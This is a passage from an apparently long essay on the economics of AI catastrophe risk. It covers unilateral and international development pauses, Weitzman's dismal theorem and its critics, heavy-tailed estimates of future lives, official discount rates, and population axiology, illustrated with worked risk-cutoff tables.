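A developer that pauses alone may let someone else go first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country whose AI is six months behind the leader's. The rival advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's discoveries. If the leader halts, the rival has less and less to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. The leader can use that time for safety research without losing its lead.

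The table gives the probability that either country causes a catastrophe. The first column of results is based on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends when one of them completes the takeoff, for example because the winner uses its AI to prevent a disaster elsewhere. In the next column, both countries continue to the end. The last column is based on the same assumption as the first, but with the length of a full-speed takeoff doubled to 36 months.

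| Policy | First arrival ends all danger | Both countries continue | First arrival ends all danger, slower takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% | 87% |
| Leader's best solo pause, about 12 months | 29% | 94% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months and keep the agreement | 6.7% | 79% | 26% |

Gan says the idea that all danger ends at the first arrival is an assumption, not a result of the model. Without that assumption, most of the apparent benefit of pausing disappears, because the rival still has its own dangerous takeoff ahead and its safety research is only half as productive as the leader's. If the leader shared its safety research and the rival adopted half of that progress, a solo pause would leave a risk of 47 percent instead of 94 percent.

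An agreement helps mainly because it lets the pause last longer. When both countries stop for only 12 months, the risk is 27 percent, barely below the 29 percent when one country pauses alone for that long.

Some domestic rules raise the worldwide risk of catastrophe when a rival is racing. A monthly limit on risk lowers the probability that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the worldwide probability from 80 to 97 percent. The limit slows development near the end, when models are most dangerous, and gives the rival time to reach the same dangerous level. Spreading the delay over the whole takeoff works better. In the best such case, with 5 percent of computing power used for capability research and 25 percent for safety, the worldwide risk is 41 percent.

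### Whether an agreement would last

Each country would gain from an agreement but would gain even more by secretly breaking it. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 units to a country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1.0. If inspectors detect cheating in time, the race resumes. With a probability p of timely detection, cheating has an expected value of 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p), which is no better than cooperating once p reaches 32 percent.

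Computing power continues to grow during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a cheating rival could catch up. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors therefore have less time to detect cheating, and adequate monitoring becomes more expensive. In the main example, after month 18.9, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country.

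The 6.7 percent figure is based on a 24-month pause, which is longer than that. In the example, a 24-month pause could last if the agreement also required the rival to match the leader's safety research, which would extend cooperation to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8. Cooperation would end sooner between countries with similar AI capabilities, because a cheater would not have to catch up first.

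All these dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The example also uses milder risks than the rest of the model. With the scenario's own risks, a race is so dangerous at first that the leader would keep waiting even if a rival cheated, so the threat to restart is not credible. Under these risks, cooperation works only between about months 6 and 10.

Whether a leader should rely on an agreement or pause alone depends on how likely the agreement is to hold. Suppose the risk is 6.7 percent if the agreement holds and 80 percent if it breaks down and both countries race. The agreement then has a lower expected risk than the 29 percent from pausing alone only if its chance of holding is above 70 percent. The true threshold is somewhat lower, because the countries would usually learn something about safety before the agreement collapsed.

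### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse another when they need it. Bad regulation could create paperwork without reducing danger. AI development could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, and enforcement could require a powerful surveillance state. Campaigns could also polarize the public and push AI companies to play down the risks.

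The type of pause affects which of these problems are likely. A leading developer needs no new authority to pause while it is ahead, and its pause ends naturally when competitors catch up. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive but notes that leads are currently only a few months long. Government bans can last longer but are more likely to become permanent or move work to the military. A well-verified international ban makes a move to the military less likely, but if it lasted longer than needed, nobody could continue development anywhere.

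Another worry is an overhang, in which computers and algorithms improve during the pause and AI advances explosively when it ends. Gan's model suggests that an overhang could also reduce risk, because a developer with more computing power passes through each dangerous level faster and spends less time operating models at that level. In the model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, but the same pause raises it if it starts after month 12.8. This result assumes that a step is equally dangerous however quickly a developer takes it. If hurried steps are much more dangerous, the added danger could outweigh the benefit of spending less time at each level.

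Bostrom also worries that a pause could cause a recession and make people more willing to fight over what they have. Reed's guest is relatively unconcerned about growth, because businesses and households are far from making full use of existing models. He also thinks fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be able to slow development substantially. That would make a pause easier to organize, though getting them to trust one another could still be hard.

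Even if calls for a pause fail, they may have useful side effects, such as more money for safety research. Another reason Bostrom gives for pausing late, if at all, is that AI just short of superintelligence might speed up research on ageing, so fewer people would die during the wait.

In the worked example, whether a pause is worthwhile depends on the chance that it becomes permanent. Suppose A1 is 35, its value when successful AI gives people another 1,400 years, and future people are given no weight. A one-year pause that cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent is then worthwhile if the chance that it becomes permanent is below 61 percent. If the pause instead cuts a risk of 10 percent to about 4 percent, that chance must be below 7 percent, even before counting deaths during the year.

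## Heavy-tailed uncertainty and the dismal theorem

Most of the earlier inputs, such as gamma and safety productivity, entered the calculation as single numbers. An analyst who is unsure of an input can instead average over the values it might take. This fails when the distribution of those values has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are likely enough to dominate the average or leave it without a finite value. The economist Martin Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that people who judge the odds of a disaster from limited data tend to face this problem. He called his main result, published in a journal in 2009, the dismal theorem.

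### How limited data lead to an infinite value

The model has two periods, today and about two centuries from now. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, and growth is Y = ln C. With the standard curved utility function, the value today of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption is

M = β · E[C^(−γ)] = β · E[e^(−γY)],

where E stands for the expected value and β for the discount factor. The unit is worth most if the future turns out to be very poor.

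Suppose that Y follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation s. If people know both numbers, the value is finite:

M = β · e^(−γμ + γ²s²/2).

When gamma is 2, uncertainty multiplies M by e^(2s²). This factor is 1.02 when s is 0.1, 7.4 when s is 1, and about 3,000 when s is 2.

People have to estimate s from past observations. Weitzman starts from a prior, a set of initial beliefs, that favours no particular scale for s and in the simplest case is proportional to 1/s. After n observations, the probability density of a large s falls roughly as 1/s^(n+1). With 10 observations, doubling s therefore divides the density by about 2,000, but doubling s from 2 to 4 also multiplies the value of a safe unit by e^24, or about 26 billion. For large enough s, the value grows faster than the density shrinks, so the average over all possible values of s is infinite.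 More observations raise the level of s at which this begins, but the average remains infinite however many there are.

John Geweke had found this result for the normal distribution in 2001. Weitzman extended it to almost any distribution whose spread people have to estimate.

The infinity comes from possible outcomes in which people are extremely poor. With 10 observations and gamma at 2, the rising value of extra consumption starts to outweigh the falling probability when consumption drops to about 0.4 percent of today's level, or $160 a year for the average American. With 100 observations, this happens at about a ten-billion-trillionth of today's level. Weitzman adds a floor on consumption because nobody could live on so little.

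### What a floor on consumption does

Below a consumption level D, people die and their utility is zero. Weitzman derives D from the value of life. If avoiding certain death is worth L times current consumption, then

D = [1 + (γ − 1)L]^(−1/(γ−1)),

which is simply 1/(1 + L) when gamma is 2. The value of a safe unit can then be no higher than β(1 + L)². Formally, the dismal theorem is the statement that M grows without limit as L does.

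The table shows the effect of L when gamma is 2 and there is no discounting. The last column gives the share of consumption that people would give up to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

| Value of life (L) | Floor, share of today's consumption | Highest possible value of a safe future unit | Payment to avoid a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14% | 49 | 3% |
| 100 | 1% | About 10,000 | 33% |
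| 1,000 | 0.1% | About 1 million | 83% |

Weitzman takes 100 as a rough figure for an individual life and uses 1,000 to illustrate the much vaguer value of civilization. The first row uses Jones's figure. The 14 percent floor is the $5,700 a year at which Jones's utility reaches zero, and above it the two economists' utility functions are the same. Their values of L differ mainly because Jones compares a year of life with a year's consumption, while Weitzman compares a whole life with a year's consumption.

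A floor therefore makes the result finite but leaves it dependent on L, and Weitzman considers this dependence the real problem because nobody has a good estimate of what civilization is worth.

### Nordhaus's objections

*An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), develops the argument. Suppose that $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might reduce consumption to zero. With gamma above 1 and no floor, society should pay however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves like this, and Nordhaus thinks near-zero consumption should count as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

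He also doubts that the tail is so heavy. Scientists draw on physics and other prior knowledge as well as past data, and a firm upper limit on the uncertain quantity would make the average finite. The theorem also doesn't model the effects of policy. If no policy can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, those strikes don't affect the choice between policies, however bad the strikes would be.

To see how heavy real tails are, Nordhaus examined output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by more than half within a decade in 1.1 percent of country-years. If the chance of output falling below a fraction z of its earlier level is proportional to z^a, then M is finite as long as a is greater than gamma. His estimates of a range from 2.3 to 4.5, so M is finite when gamma is 2, but the lower estimates make it infinite when gamma is 3. (The draft says that with an exponent of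 3, gamma would have to be at least 4 for M to be infinite. It seems to apply a condition for the probability density to the exponent of the cumulative distribution, which makes the threshold one unit too high.) The worst collapses in the data also hit single countries that could trade with and receive aid from the rest of the world, unlike the victims of a global catastrophe.

### Weitzman's replies

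In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman agreed that the infinity is easy to remove by changing the utility function or cutting off the distribution. The answer then depends on where the analyst sets the cutoff. He also argued that a policymaker who finds heavy-tailed and thin-tailed models equally plausible should lean towards the heavy-tailed one, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe would be far worse than wrongly preparing for one.

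Nordhaus had worried that if people accepted the theorem, they would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" about countless unlikely disasters. Weitzman counted only about half a dozen serious candidates besides climate change. He thought large asteroids were less worrying because astronomers know much about their orbits and how often they hit the Earth. Advanced AI is more like climate change in this respect because there are no past cases to count.

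Nordhaus also argued that society could wait and change course if warning signs appeared. Weitzman replied that about 35 percent of the carbon dioxide people emit is still in the air a century later, so the warning could come too late. Waiting to act on AI risk likewise helps only if clear warnings come before an irreversible loss of control.

Two years later, in a symposium with Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was more committed to these basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

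### Which objections survive

Antony Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorted criticisms of the dismal theorem into those about policy, the tail and the utility function. He found only the last group convincing.

The policy objection starts from the fact that M is the value of the first extra unit, not of a whole programme. In one example, future consumption is the same as today's, except for a 1 percent chance that it is zero. With gamma at 2 and no discounting, the first unit set aside for the future is infinitely valuable, but the best amount to set aside is only 13 percent of today's consumption. If the chance is one in 10,000, the best amount is 3 percent.

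Millner replies that this assumes people can deliver consumption to the future with certainty. Climate policy only changes the odds of different outcomes, as does AI safety research. If the tail stays heavy enough under every available policy, expected welfare is always minus infinity. He finds that this can happen once gamma exceeds 1.5, given standard assumptions about warming and the damage it causes.

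Millner notes that another common way of representing ignorance leads to an exponential prior for s, which he argues would make the tail thin. The tail would be thinner than Weitzman's, but if growth is normal for any given s, M is still infinite, because e^(2s²) rises faster than an exponential prior falls. A firm upper limit on s would make M finite.

Changing the utility function works better. Millner uses one that resembles the standard function at ordinary incomes but stays finite at zero consumption. Lower values of its parameter ν make zero consumption worse. In his example, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 lowers M by a factor of about 100 million, but raising it further has little effect. Bounded utility also prevents sufficiently improbable events from changing which of two policies is better. But someone still has to choose ν, which Millner regards as an ethical question about how bad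 a catastrophe is.

Asking the public may not settle the question, because Millner shows that even if each person's utility is bounded, total welfare can be unbounded when a few people are extremely risk-averse.

According to Millner, Pindyck tried a different fix, a limit on the value of an extra unit of consumption. Depending on the limit, people may even prefer a heavy-tailed risk to a thin-tailed one.

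### Does the theorem apply to AI?

Few economists have applied the theorem to AI. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in his list of possible catastrophes and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement", but neither analysed the risk. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh says that Jones's work on safety budgets supports a similar conclusion to the theorem's without relying on it. He also discusses *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), which covers scenarios from human extinction to extreme abundance. He says that in its model even a small chance of catastrophe can justify substantial spending on safety, and that under some assumptions people would rather not develop the technology at all. A large but finite loss is enough to produce such conclusions.

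The theorem does not apply directly to extinction in Jones's models, because death has a utility of zero. A 1 percent risk of extinction therefore reduces expected welfare by 1 percent. Uncertainty about the risk cannot create a heavy tail either, since a probability cannot exceed 1. M measures the value of extra future consumption, which is zero if nobody is left to consume it.

With gamma at 2, the loss from survival in extreme poverty has no upper limit, unlike the loss from extinction. Jones's utility function is then 7 − 1/c, which is 6 at today's average US consumption and −93 at 1 percent of that average. A catastrophe that left everyone alive at 1 percent would count as a loss 16.5 times as large as extinction, and at 0.1 percent the loss would be 167 times as large. If the probability of such outcomes fell slowly enough as consumption approached zero, the expected loss would be infinite.

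This reflects the utility function more than it reflects AI, since people on very low incomes do value their lives. Millner adds that few people could survive at such low consumption, and a smaller population reduces the total loss. With gamma at 2, the total loss stays finite if the number of survivors falls at least in proportion to consumption. The theorem would be harder to dismiss if an AI catastrophe could make life worse than death, without limit, in ways unrelated to poverty.

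Heavy tails can also make AI's benefits infinite. When gamma is below 1, utility has no upper bound, and expected utility is infinite if people have to estimate the spread of the growth rate. When gamma is exactly 1, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so expected utility is infinite only if the tail is so heavy that the growth rate has no mean. If growth without AI is just as uncertain, both sides of the comparison are infinite, so there is no risk cutoff.

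The same thing can happen with longer lives. Suppose the death rate after a successful launch is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 0.14 percent a year, which averages to Bostrom's 0.07 percent. Life expectancy is one divided by the death rate, so its average over this range is infinite. Capping life expectancy at 10,000 years makes the average about 2,600 years, and capping it at a million years makes the average about 5,900. Raising the cap from 10,000 to a million years only moves the risk cutoff from 98.5 to 99.3 percent, because the cutoff was already close to its maximum.

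### The number of future lives

Heavy tails matter more for the size of the future, if future lives count at all. Leigh mentions that trillions of people could still be born, and he also cites an estimate of a billion billion future people for each person who has ever lived. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so that estimate implies 10^29 future people.

A Pareto distribution is a simple way to represent this uncertainty. Suppose that if humanity survives, there will be at least 10 future lives for each person now alive, or 80 billion in total. The chance of more than N future lives per living person is then (10/N)^a, where a lower exponent a means a heavier tail. If a is above 1, the mean is 10a/(a − 1), and the fraction p of outcomes with the most lives contributes a share p^(1−1/a) of that mean.

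With an exponent of 2, the top 1 percent of cases supply 10 percent of the expected number of lives. With an exponent of 1.1, they supply 66 percent, and the top one in a million supply 28 percent. With an exponent of 1 or below, the mean does not exist. A simulation with 1,000 random draws would miss the one-in-a-million cases 99.9 percent of the time, so its average would usually be too low.

The median is a poor guide to the mean. Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.1 raises the median from 14 to 19 lives per living person, but it raises the mean from 20 to 110. If each future life counts as one unit in the worked example, with A1 = 2, F0 = F1 and k = 0, the risk cutoff is 1/(2 + F), where F is the mean. The increase in the mean therefore lowers the cutoff from 4.5 percent to 0.9 percent.

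### Caps and truncation

One way to get a finite mean is to set a cap and count every case above it as if it were at the cap. The next table shows the resulting risk cutoffs.

| Pareto exponent | Cap of 1 trillion lives | Cap of 10^18 lives | Cap of 10^29 lives | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 1.1 | 2.9% | 1.1% | 0.91% | 0.89% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.57% | 0.23% | No finite mean |
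| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.0014% | About 1 in 22 billion | No finite mean |

The cap hardly matters when the exponent is 2, but it determines the answer when the exponent is 0.5. In the second case, an analyst who chose the trillion-life cap would accept a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, while one who chose either higher cap would reject it, even though they agree about everything else.

Truncation deletes the extreme cases and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. With an exponent of 1.1, deleting everything above 10,000 lives per living person removes only one case in 2,000 but halves the mean, from 110 to 55. A reviewer could easily mistake the truncation for a harmless simplification.

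Physical limits on energy and space might justify a cap, but they are uncertain too. If an analyst averages over possible caps and their distribution has a heavy enough tail, the mean is infinite again. Heavy tails similarly dominate an average over exponents. Equal credence in exponents of 2 and 1.1 gives a mean of 65 and a cutoff of 1.5 percent, which is much closer to the cutoff for 1.1 than to the cutoff for 2. Even a 1 percent credence in an exponent of 1 makes the average infinite.

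A very large future does not necessarily push the cutoff to zero. If successful AI made the future 5 percent more valuable, the cutoff would approach 4.8 percent as the number of lives grew, because the possible gain and the possible loss would both grow too.

Nordhaus illustrates a practical check with rules about how close to an earthquake fault people may build. Planners work out the safe distance for the worst earthquake they expect in a century, then repeat the calculation for rarer and rarer ones. If the distance stops growing, they can ignore anything rarer. The same check on the table shows that, as the cap rises, the cutoff settles near 0.9 percent if the exponent is 1.1 but keeps falling if the exponent is 1 or lower. In that case, analysts who report a single figure have to defend their cap as carefully as their estimate of the risk.

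## Discounting the future

Analysts can keep a very large future from dominating a calculation by discounting it instead of capping it. The discount rate is the percentage by which they mark down later benefits for each year of delay. At 3 percent, a year of life a century from now counts about 5 percent as much as a year of life today, and an endless stream of years is worth only about 33 years today. A high rate can make taking the risk look better or worse, because it reduces the value of both the future that a catastrophe would destroy and the centuries of extra life that AI might bring.

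### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually build the rate from three parts, using a formula named after the mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = ρ + γg + L.

Pure time preference, ρ, marks down later welfare only because it is later. The next part, γg, reflects growing wealth, where gamma (γ) is the curvature parameter and g is the yearly growth of consumption. If people get 2 percent richer each year and gamma is 1, an extra dollar loses 2 percent of its value each year. L allows for the chance that a catastrophe prevents the benefit from arriving. The UK government's current values, which Freeman and Groom (2026) set out in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, are 0.5 percent for ρ, 1 for gamma, 2 percent for g and 1 percent for L, so the discount rate, ρ + γg + L, is 3.5 percent.

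That rate applies to sums of money. Jones and Bostrom measure welfare directly, and their models already contain most of what the rule adds.

| Reason to mark down later benefits | Where Jones includes it | Where Bostrom includes it |
|---|---|---|
| They come later | Pure time preference | Pure time preference |
| People will be richer | The utility function | The quality weights, if at all |
| People may have died | The ordinary death rate | The death rates before and after launch |
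| AI may have killed everyone | The one-time extinction risk | The risk at launch |

An analyst who used the full 3.5 percent rate in either model would count growing wealth and the chance of catastrophe twice. Bostrom warns against raising the discount rate to account for the chance that people die before they can enjoy later benefits, since the death rates already include that chance.

The UK government avoids a similar mistake by discounting health benefits at only 1.5 percent, on the grounds that a year of healthy life does not lose value as people get richer. Freeman and Groom would instead convert health into money and discount it at the ordinary rate. If the monetary value of health rises by 2 percent a year, the two methods give nearly the same answer.

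The growth term causes a further problem because AI could itself change growth. If AI raised consumption growth to 10 percent a year, the UK's other values would imply a discount rate of 11.5 percent instead of 3.5 percent, so no single rate fits both a future with AI and a future without it. For the largest and most transformational projects, Freeman and Groom recommend analysing welfare explicitly, as the AI models do, rather than relying on a standard rate.

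### Official rates in 2026

US agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget. The version in force, from 2003, has two discount rates. According to the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*, 3 percent represents the "social rate of time preference" and 7 percent the average pre-tax return on private capital. The 3 percent rate includes the effect of growing wealth, so it is not pure time preference, despite its name.

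The Biden administration replaced both rates with a default of 2 percent in November 2023, after proposing 1.7 percent in its draft, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to bring back the 2003 version of Circular A-4 (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). The Environmental Protection Agency has since told its staff to use the older rates, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

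The UK Treasury's Green Book covers the appraisal of public projects. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which accompanies the February 2026 edition, sets the discount rate at 3.5 percent for short-term proposals. In June, Freeman and Groom recommended 3 percent for the first 30 years and lower rates after that. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) includes a formal government response, so anyone appraising a real project should check whether the rate has changed.

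| Guidance | Yearly rate | Value today of $1 million in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2003 version, in force | 3% | $412,000 |
| US, 2003 version, in force | 7% | $131,000 |
| US, 2023 version, revoked | 2% | $552,000 |
| UK, February 2026 edition | 3.5% | $356,000 |
| UK review, standard projects | 3% | $412,000 |
| UK review, "social insurance" projects | 1.5% | $640,000 |

The last row is for projects that pay off most when society is doing badly, such as pandemic preparedness. Freeman and Groom give them a lower discount rate because help is worth more to people who have become poor. Some AI safety spending would be a natural candidate for this rate, particularly if it protected people in a disaster they survived. Compared with the 3.5 percent rate, the lower rate would raise the present value of a benefit 30 years away by about 80 percent.

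### The worked example at 3 percent

With no weight on future people, a constant discount rate simply adds to the death rate. A living person's remaining life is worth A0 = 1/(m0 + ρ) years without AI and A1 = 1/(m1 + ρ) years with it. The risk cutoff becomes

x* = 1 − A0/A1 = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ).

Bostrom assumes an annual death rate of 1/40 without AI and 1/1,400 with it, if people survive its arrival. Without discounting, developing AI raises expected years of life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a person can expect 18.2 discounted years of life without AI (A0) and 32.6 after surviving its arrival (A1), which lowers the cutoff to 44 percent. The first century supplies 95 percent of A1, so even immortality would raise the cutoff only to 45 percent.

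| Pure time preference | A0, in years | A1, in years | Cutoff, same quality of life | Cutoff, life after AI twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 33.3 | 175 | 81% | 90% |
| 1.5% | 25 | 63.6 | 61% | 80% |
| 3% | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44% | 72% |
| 5% | 13.3 | 19.7 | 32% | 66% |

Without discounting, quality of life hardly affects the cutoff when people can expect to live another 1,400 years. At a 3 percent discount rate, doubling quality of life raises the cutoff by 28 percentage points, because most of the extra years count for little.

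Bostrom uses 1.5, 3 and 5 percent as low, medium and high rates, and describes 3 percent as standard. That is a common rate for discounting money, but he uses it for pure time preference alone, which the UK government puts at 0.5 percent. Some people may be that impatient about their own lives, but the official rates are not evidence of it because they mostly reflect factors other than pure time preference. At the UK's 0.5 percent, the cutoff is 81 percent.

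### How discounting changes the best delay

In Bostrom's timing model, the best delay balances further safety progress against the deaths that occur during the wait. If AI only lengthens life, discounting makes the best delay longer, because it removes most of the value of the extra centuries but little of the value of the nearer years that people could lose in a failed launch.

The effect can reverse if AI also makes life better. Waiting then delays an improvement that people would start enjoying immediately, and impatient people mind the delay more. The table applies his formula to the earlier example, in which the initial risk is 50 percent and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

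| Pure time preference | Best delay, same quality of life | Twice as good after AI | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years | 9.1 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years | 6.0 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years | 2.4 years |

The improvement in quality does not have to be large. From the same formula, discounting shortens the delay whenever

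q1/q0 > 1 + (m0 − m1)/r,

where r is the continuous rate at which safety research reduces the risk. In this example the break-even value is 1.23, so life after AI has to be only 23 percent better. If research removed just 1 percent of the risk a year, life would have to be about 3.4 times as good. Slow research makes the best delay long if it is worth waiting at all, and many people would die before the better life began.

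Bostrom notes that even if people stopped dying altogether, it could still be best to launch AI eventually, provided that it would improve their lives. The case for launching then depends on impatience. Suppose AI would double people's quality of life, and research still removes a tenth of the remaining risk that AI kills them each year. With 3 percent pure time preference, they should launch once the risk falls to 11 percent. At 0.5 percent they should wait until it is 2.3 percent, and with no time preference they should keep waiting as long as the risk keeps falling.

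These results assume a constant annual discount rate, but people often discount the immediate future much more steeply. Bostrom gives the example of a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the cold water. That hesitation would imply a discount rate of around 50 percent a minute. Decision-makers who were similarly reluctant to launch AI might postpone it each time the planned date arrived. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but worries that it could happen if a single company or an international body controls the timing.

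### When a lower rate justifies more risk

A planner who adds up everyone's welfare has to account for births as well as deaths. Jones's model discounts total welfare at a yearly rate of ρ − b + m, where ρ is the rate of pure time preference, b is the birth rate, and m is the death rate. His baseline for ρ − b is 1 percent. He then lowers it to −0.45 percent, which could mean no pure time preference and a birth rate of 0.45 percent.

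The next table gives the value of each future when AI immediately brings infinite consumption and gamma is 3. Values are in years of life at the highest possible utility, summed over the whole population and divided by the number of people alive today.

| | Rate net of births 1% | Rate net of births −0.45% |
|---|---|---|
| Future without AI | 48.7 | 180 |
| Future with infinite consumption | 50 | 182 |
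| Future with infinite consumption and half the death rate | 66.7 | 2,000 |
| Cutoff, infinite consumption only | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| Cutoff, with half the death rate as well | 26.9% | 91.0% |

If AI brings only wealth, a lower rate favours caution. Ordinary growth would bring people close to maximum utility within several decades, so infinite consumption gives them a head start worth only 1.3 years at the higher rate and 1.7 at the lower one. Extinction would destroy the whole future, which is worth about 49 years at the higher rate and 180 at the lower one. The cutoff approaches zero as the combined rate approaches zero.

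Longer lives change the result because their benefit continues indefinitely. If AI halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, the combined rate in the baseline falls from 2 to 1.5 percent, making the future a third more valuable. With the lower rate net of births, the combined rate falls from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, making the future 11 times as valuable. Gamma has little influence here. Even with gamma at 2, switching from the baseline to the lower rate raises the cutoff from 30.4 to 91.2 percent.

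The 91 percent figure depends on how close the combined rate is to zero. If the rate net of births were −0.5 percent, the future would have infinite value with AI but finite value without it, so any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable. If that rate were zero, the cutoff would be about 51 percent.

A lower discount rate raises the cutoff even without faster population growth, though faster growth helps to push it as high as 91 percent. Jones also found a cutoff of 50 percent in his example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting. In a simple extension of that example, AI halves the death rate and the population adjusts gradually. The cutoff is then 17 percent at a 2 percent discount rate, 25 percent at 1 percent and 50 percent at zero, because most of the extra years of life come late.

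### Should later welfare count for less?

Discounting for growing wealth and the chance of dying reflects how well off people will be and whether they will be alive. Pure time preference gives people's welfare less weight only because it comes later. Its opponents argue that a death is equally bad whenever it happens. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, recommended a rate of zero for the Green Book because it finds favouring present generations hard to justify morally. At 3 percent, preventing one death today is as good as preventing 19 a century from now or almost 7 trillion a thousand years from now. Even at 0.5 percent, the thousand-year figure is about 150.

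Defenders of a positive rate worry that a zero rate would require too much of people now. If the future is long enough, a gain of one dollar a year forever could justify almost any one-time sacrifice. Growing wealth weakens this argument for ordinary investments, because later people will need the dollar less. It doesn't weaken the argument in the same way for preventing extinction, which preserves later people's whole lives. Opponents can reply that morality may limit how much people have to give up for others, which would protect living people without treating later deaths as less bad.

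Another defence is that people are impatient and a democratic government should respect their preferences. Freeman and Groom keep the UK's 0.5 percent on the basis of the best available evidence and expert opinion, but say that good estimates of society's preferences are scarce. People's impatience about their own pleasures is also weak evidence for how a government should treat later generations, because someone who spends their savings early bears the consequences themselves, while a government that discounts later generations imposes them on people who have no vote.

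People also care more about their children than about distant descendants, and many philosophers think such partiality is permissible. This partiality would justify giving less weight to more distant generations, but not a fixed reduction every year. It would also not apply to the later years of people who are already alive.

A discount rate does not distinguish between people alive today and people not yet born. A child born today could still be alive in a hundred years, and a 3 percent rate discounts that child's life at that point as heavily as the life of someone born then. An analyst who wants to exclude future people needs a separate argument.

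## Population axiology and the number of people counted

Arguments for including or excluding future people come from population axiology, the study of how good outcomes are when they differ in who exists and how many. In the worked example, they determine F0 and F1, the value of future people without AI and with successful AI. To isolate the effect of this choice, suppose both have the same value, F, and that none of it survives a catastrophe. The risk cutoff is then

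x* = (A1 − A0) / (A1 + F).

F appears only in the denominator, as something a catastrophe would destroy.

### Four ways to value future people

The total view adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, so F is the number of future people multiplied by their average welfare. Its main attraction is impartiality, since a happy life counts the same whoever lives it and whenever. On this view, creating someone who lives happily for 50 years is as good as giving 50 more happy years to someone already alive (Lewis 2018, *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*). The view's best-known difficulty is that it implies that, however happy a population of billions is, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

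Treating extra years and extra people as interchangeable also affects the value of AI. If the world could hold only a fixed number of people, longer lives would leave room for fewer births. AI that lengthened lives without improving them would then add no value on the total view, and the cutoff would be zero.

The average view ranks outcomes by average welfare per person. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because adding people whose lives are barely worth living lowers the average. It also makes the size of the future much less important. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average lifetime welfare of 1. Another trillion people with a welfare of 2 would raise the average to 1.91, and another 10 trillion would raise it to 1.99. The main difficulty is that adding a happy person whose welfare is below average makes the world worse, even if nobody else is affected. In a world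 full of misery, the view would also count adding people who suffer slightly less than average as an improvement.

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that the average view behaves more like the total view when a choice leaves a large "background population" unaffected. Let N be the number of people in the background and b their average welfare. Adding n people with welfare w changes the average by n(w − b)/(N + n). If N is much larger than n, this is nearly proportional to n(w − b), so each extra life counts for its welfare minus b.

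Critical-level views also subtract a constant from each person's welfare before adding up the results, as Thornley explains, but their supporters choose the constant directly. Adding lives barely worth living then no longer improves the world. However, lives just below the critical level count as bad, although they are good for the people who live them, so creating a few miserable people can be better than creating many moderately happy ones. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* argues that critical-level views cannot avoid some conclusions of this kind. It also criticizes views that replace the single level with a range, within which an extra life makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good.

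Person-affecting views give little or no weight to creating new people, so F is zero or close to it. Their main appeal is that someone who never exists can't miss anything. But most large decisions change who will exist because, as Bostrom (2003) notes in *Astronomical Waste*, they change which sperm fertilizes which egg. A policy that poisons the air a century from now would then harm almost nobody in particular, because the people breathing it would not otherwise have been born. Many supporters also want to count future misery but not future happiness, which would make F negative.

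Greaves's *Population axiology* finds that all these theories face serious objections. Philosophers have proved that no axiology can satisfy certain sets of conditions, even though each condition seems compelling by itself. Choosing an axiology therefore involves deciding which intuition to give up.

### The worked example with future people

At a 3 percent discount rate, A0 is 18.2 years and A1 is 32.6 years. The next table shows the cutoffs if future people are worth 10 times A1 on the total view.

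| View | F | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 × A1 | 4.0% |
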